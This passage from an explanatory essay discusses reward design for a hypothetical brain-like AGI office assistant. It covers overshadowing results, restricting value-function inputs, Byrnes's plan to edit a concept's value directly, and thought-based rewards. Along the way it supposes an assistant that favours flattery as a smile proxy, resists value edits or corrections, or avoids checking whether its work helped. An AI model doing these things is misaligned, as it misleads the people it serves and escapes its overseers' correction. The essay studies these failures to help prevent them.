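| What mattered in earlier training | Overshadowing of the colour | Overshadowing of the character |
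|---|---|---|
| Colour | 6.6 | 21.3 |
| Character | 29.0 | 5.4 |
| The combination | 25.7 | 21.6 |

Training on characters largely protected a new character from overshadowing by a colour, even though colours were easier to learn about. The remaining overshadowing, 5.4 points, was not significantly different from zero. Learning to use both kinds of cue did not protect the new character.

These figures include only people who later said they had used the kind of cue their earlier training favoured, which was 61% of the group trained on characters and 75% of the group trained on colours. This selection probably exaggerates the effect, because people who say they relied on characters are likely to have learned about characters whatever the reason. But the earlier training clearly changed what people did. After training on characters, 44 of 72 people said they had relied on characters, compared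 with eight of 99 in the first experiment.

For the office assistant, the designers could start with tasks in which the reward depends on what happens to people's projects, while smiles occur at random. The assistant might then pay more attention to projects than to faces in later training. As with blocking, this requires an initial reward that doesn't follow smiles. The experiment continued the earlier tasks alongside the new ones, so it doesn't show how long the protection would last if the earlier tasks stopped.

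The simple linear predictor would not transfer anything, because what it learns about one input has no effect on the weight of another. For a value function to transfer what it learns, its concepts of different projects would have to share something, such as a common unit or a mechanism for attention. The category would also have to be narrow enough, because if the assistant learned that people's mental states matter, it might attend to what they need but also to whether they believe they got it.

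### Restricting what the value function can use

Designers of a brain-like AGI would have some options that an experimenter with a rat does not. They could disconnect the concept of a smile from the value function, which would then have to predict the reward from the other active concepts. Each Thought Assessor already has its own inputs, so this would not require a new kind of learning.

Designers would have to find the right inputs to disconnect. A world-model learned from scratch has no labels, and many of its concepts could carry the same information as a smile. The assistant might represent a cheerful voice, a relaxed posture or the thought that things went well. If designers disconnect only the smile, one of these could gain the value that the smile would have gained. Disconnecting everything related to people's reactions may leave the assistant unable to judge whether it has upset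 someone.

Restricting the value function's inputs also doesn't change what the smile detector rewards. Suppose helping someone brings a smile 80% of the time and flattery brings one 95% of the time. A value function without smiles as an input could still learn from the agent's actions, and would eventually assign a value of about 0.8 to helping and about 0.95 to flattery.

### Setting a concept's value directly

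More drastically, designers could skip the competition for credit. In 2023, Byrnes described a plan, which he called mediocre, in which an AGI learns about the world until it has a concept of human flourishing, and designers then edit its value function to give that concept a very high value. The AGI could learn the concept from human language, since it would need the concept to understand what people mean when they talk about flourishing.

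Byrnes compares this to a person whose greatest idol tells them the moon is wonderful, and who then starts to like moon posters and moon-themed trading cards. In his simplified model, the value of a thought is roughly a weighted average of the values of its parts, so a high value for the moon makes most thoughts about the moon more attractive. A high value for human flourishing should likewise make plans that involve it more attractive.

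To carry out the plan, the designers have to find the concept. Byrnes's first suggestion is to show the AGI videos and record which of its neurons are active when someone says "human flourishing". But those neurons might instead represent a person saying the words, or saying them in a video, so the designers would need to study when else the neurons are active and what they connect to.

A concept that refers to the AGI itself is harder to find. To identify "I am being helpful", designers would have to catch the AGI being sincerely helpful, and its behaviour would not show whether it was sincere. This is one reason Byrnes chose human flourishing as his example. For the office assistant, "people getting help" would be a better target than "I am helping", because designers can show it examples of other people getting help.

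The AGI's concept might also be a poor one. If its concept of help tracked only smiles, editing the value assigned to that concept would directly install a proxy. A commenter on the plan argues that the AGI might then reject a correction, because an agent uses its current values to decide whether to accept one. Byrnes agrees that an AGI could end up valuing the wrong thing, but he thinks people can value things they can't observe.

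The plan also leaves the problem of concept extrapolation unsolved. The AGI might have to decide whether "human flourishing" covers people who have changed themselves so much that they hardly seem human. The designers would have no control over the answer, and Byrnes says they would have to hope for the best.

Byrnes suggests that designers might set all the other values to zero, but then the AGI might neglect useful tasks such as recharging its batteries. He thinks the AGI would probably need to learn to value steps that lead to flourishing. Those steps could eventually compete with flourishing itself, though he expects them to have less value because their value comes from flourishing.

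The edit is also difficult to time, because the AGI has to understand the concept first but must not yet be willing and able to resist the edit. If the designers left the smile detector on afterwards, its rewards would start to change the AGI's values again, so the plan is to edit the values once and give no continuing reward that would revise them. Byrnes doesn't claim to know whether the result would be good.

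### Rewards that depend on thoughts

The remaining proposal replaces the smile detector with a reward function that responds partly to what the AGI is thinking. Byrnes believes human social drives work this way. For example, someone may realise an hour after a confusing conversation that an important person was complimenting them, and find this rewarding even though nothing visible happened at that moment.

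His explanation uses a fear of spiders. Suppose innate circuits can detect only visible spiders. A person who closes their eyes near a spider would feel better and gradually learn that unseen spiders are harmless. To prevent this, the brain needs a learned predictor before the reward function as well as after it. The first predictor learns which thoughts accompany visible spiders, then triggers a real negative reward when the person merely believes a spider is nearby. The value function therefore keeps receiving evidence that unseen spiders are bad.

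An assistant could have a similar predictor for help. It would learn from cases where a person clearly got what they needed, and would trigger the reward whenever the assistant believed it had helped, with or without a camera. Flattery would not earn the reward, because the assistant would know it hadn't helped. The same approach might distinguish misleading someone from getting caught, which a reward based only on visible events can't do reliably.

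But the first predictor also has to learn from examples. If the designers train it on smiles, smiles and help will compete there too, and the value function will learn from its mistakes. Training it on carefully checked cases of help would be better, but even these may contain a common proxy. The designers would also have to limit how it learns from cases that no sensor can check. Otherwise it would learn that unseen help doesn't count, just as a person might learn that unseen spiders are harmless.

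Rewarding an assistant for its thoughts also gives it a reason to have the thoughts that earn the reward. Byrnes suggests that people imagine how they look to others perhaps thousands of times a day, because imagined approval is slightly rewarding. An assistant might similarly dwell on the help it has given, or avoid checking whether its work helped.

Byrnes considers designing such reward functions an unsolved problem. Human drives vary in strength, and he thinks a very strong or very weak drive can cause serious psychological problems, so designers would probably have to find suitable settings by experiment. But an automatic search is useless if every reward function it can choose from is bad. Success in tests also might not carry over to the real world. For example, an AI could learn to feel compassion for the other AIs in its test environment but remain indifferent to people.
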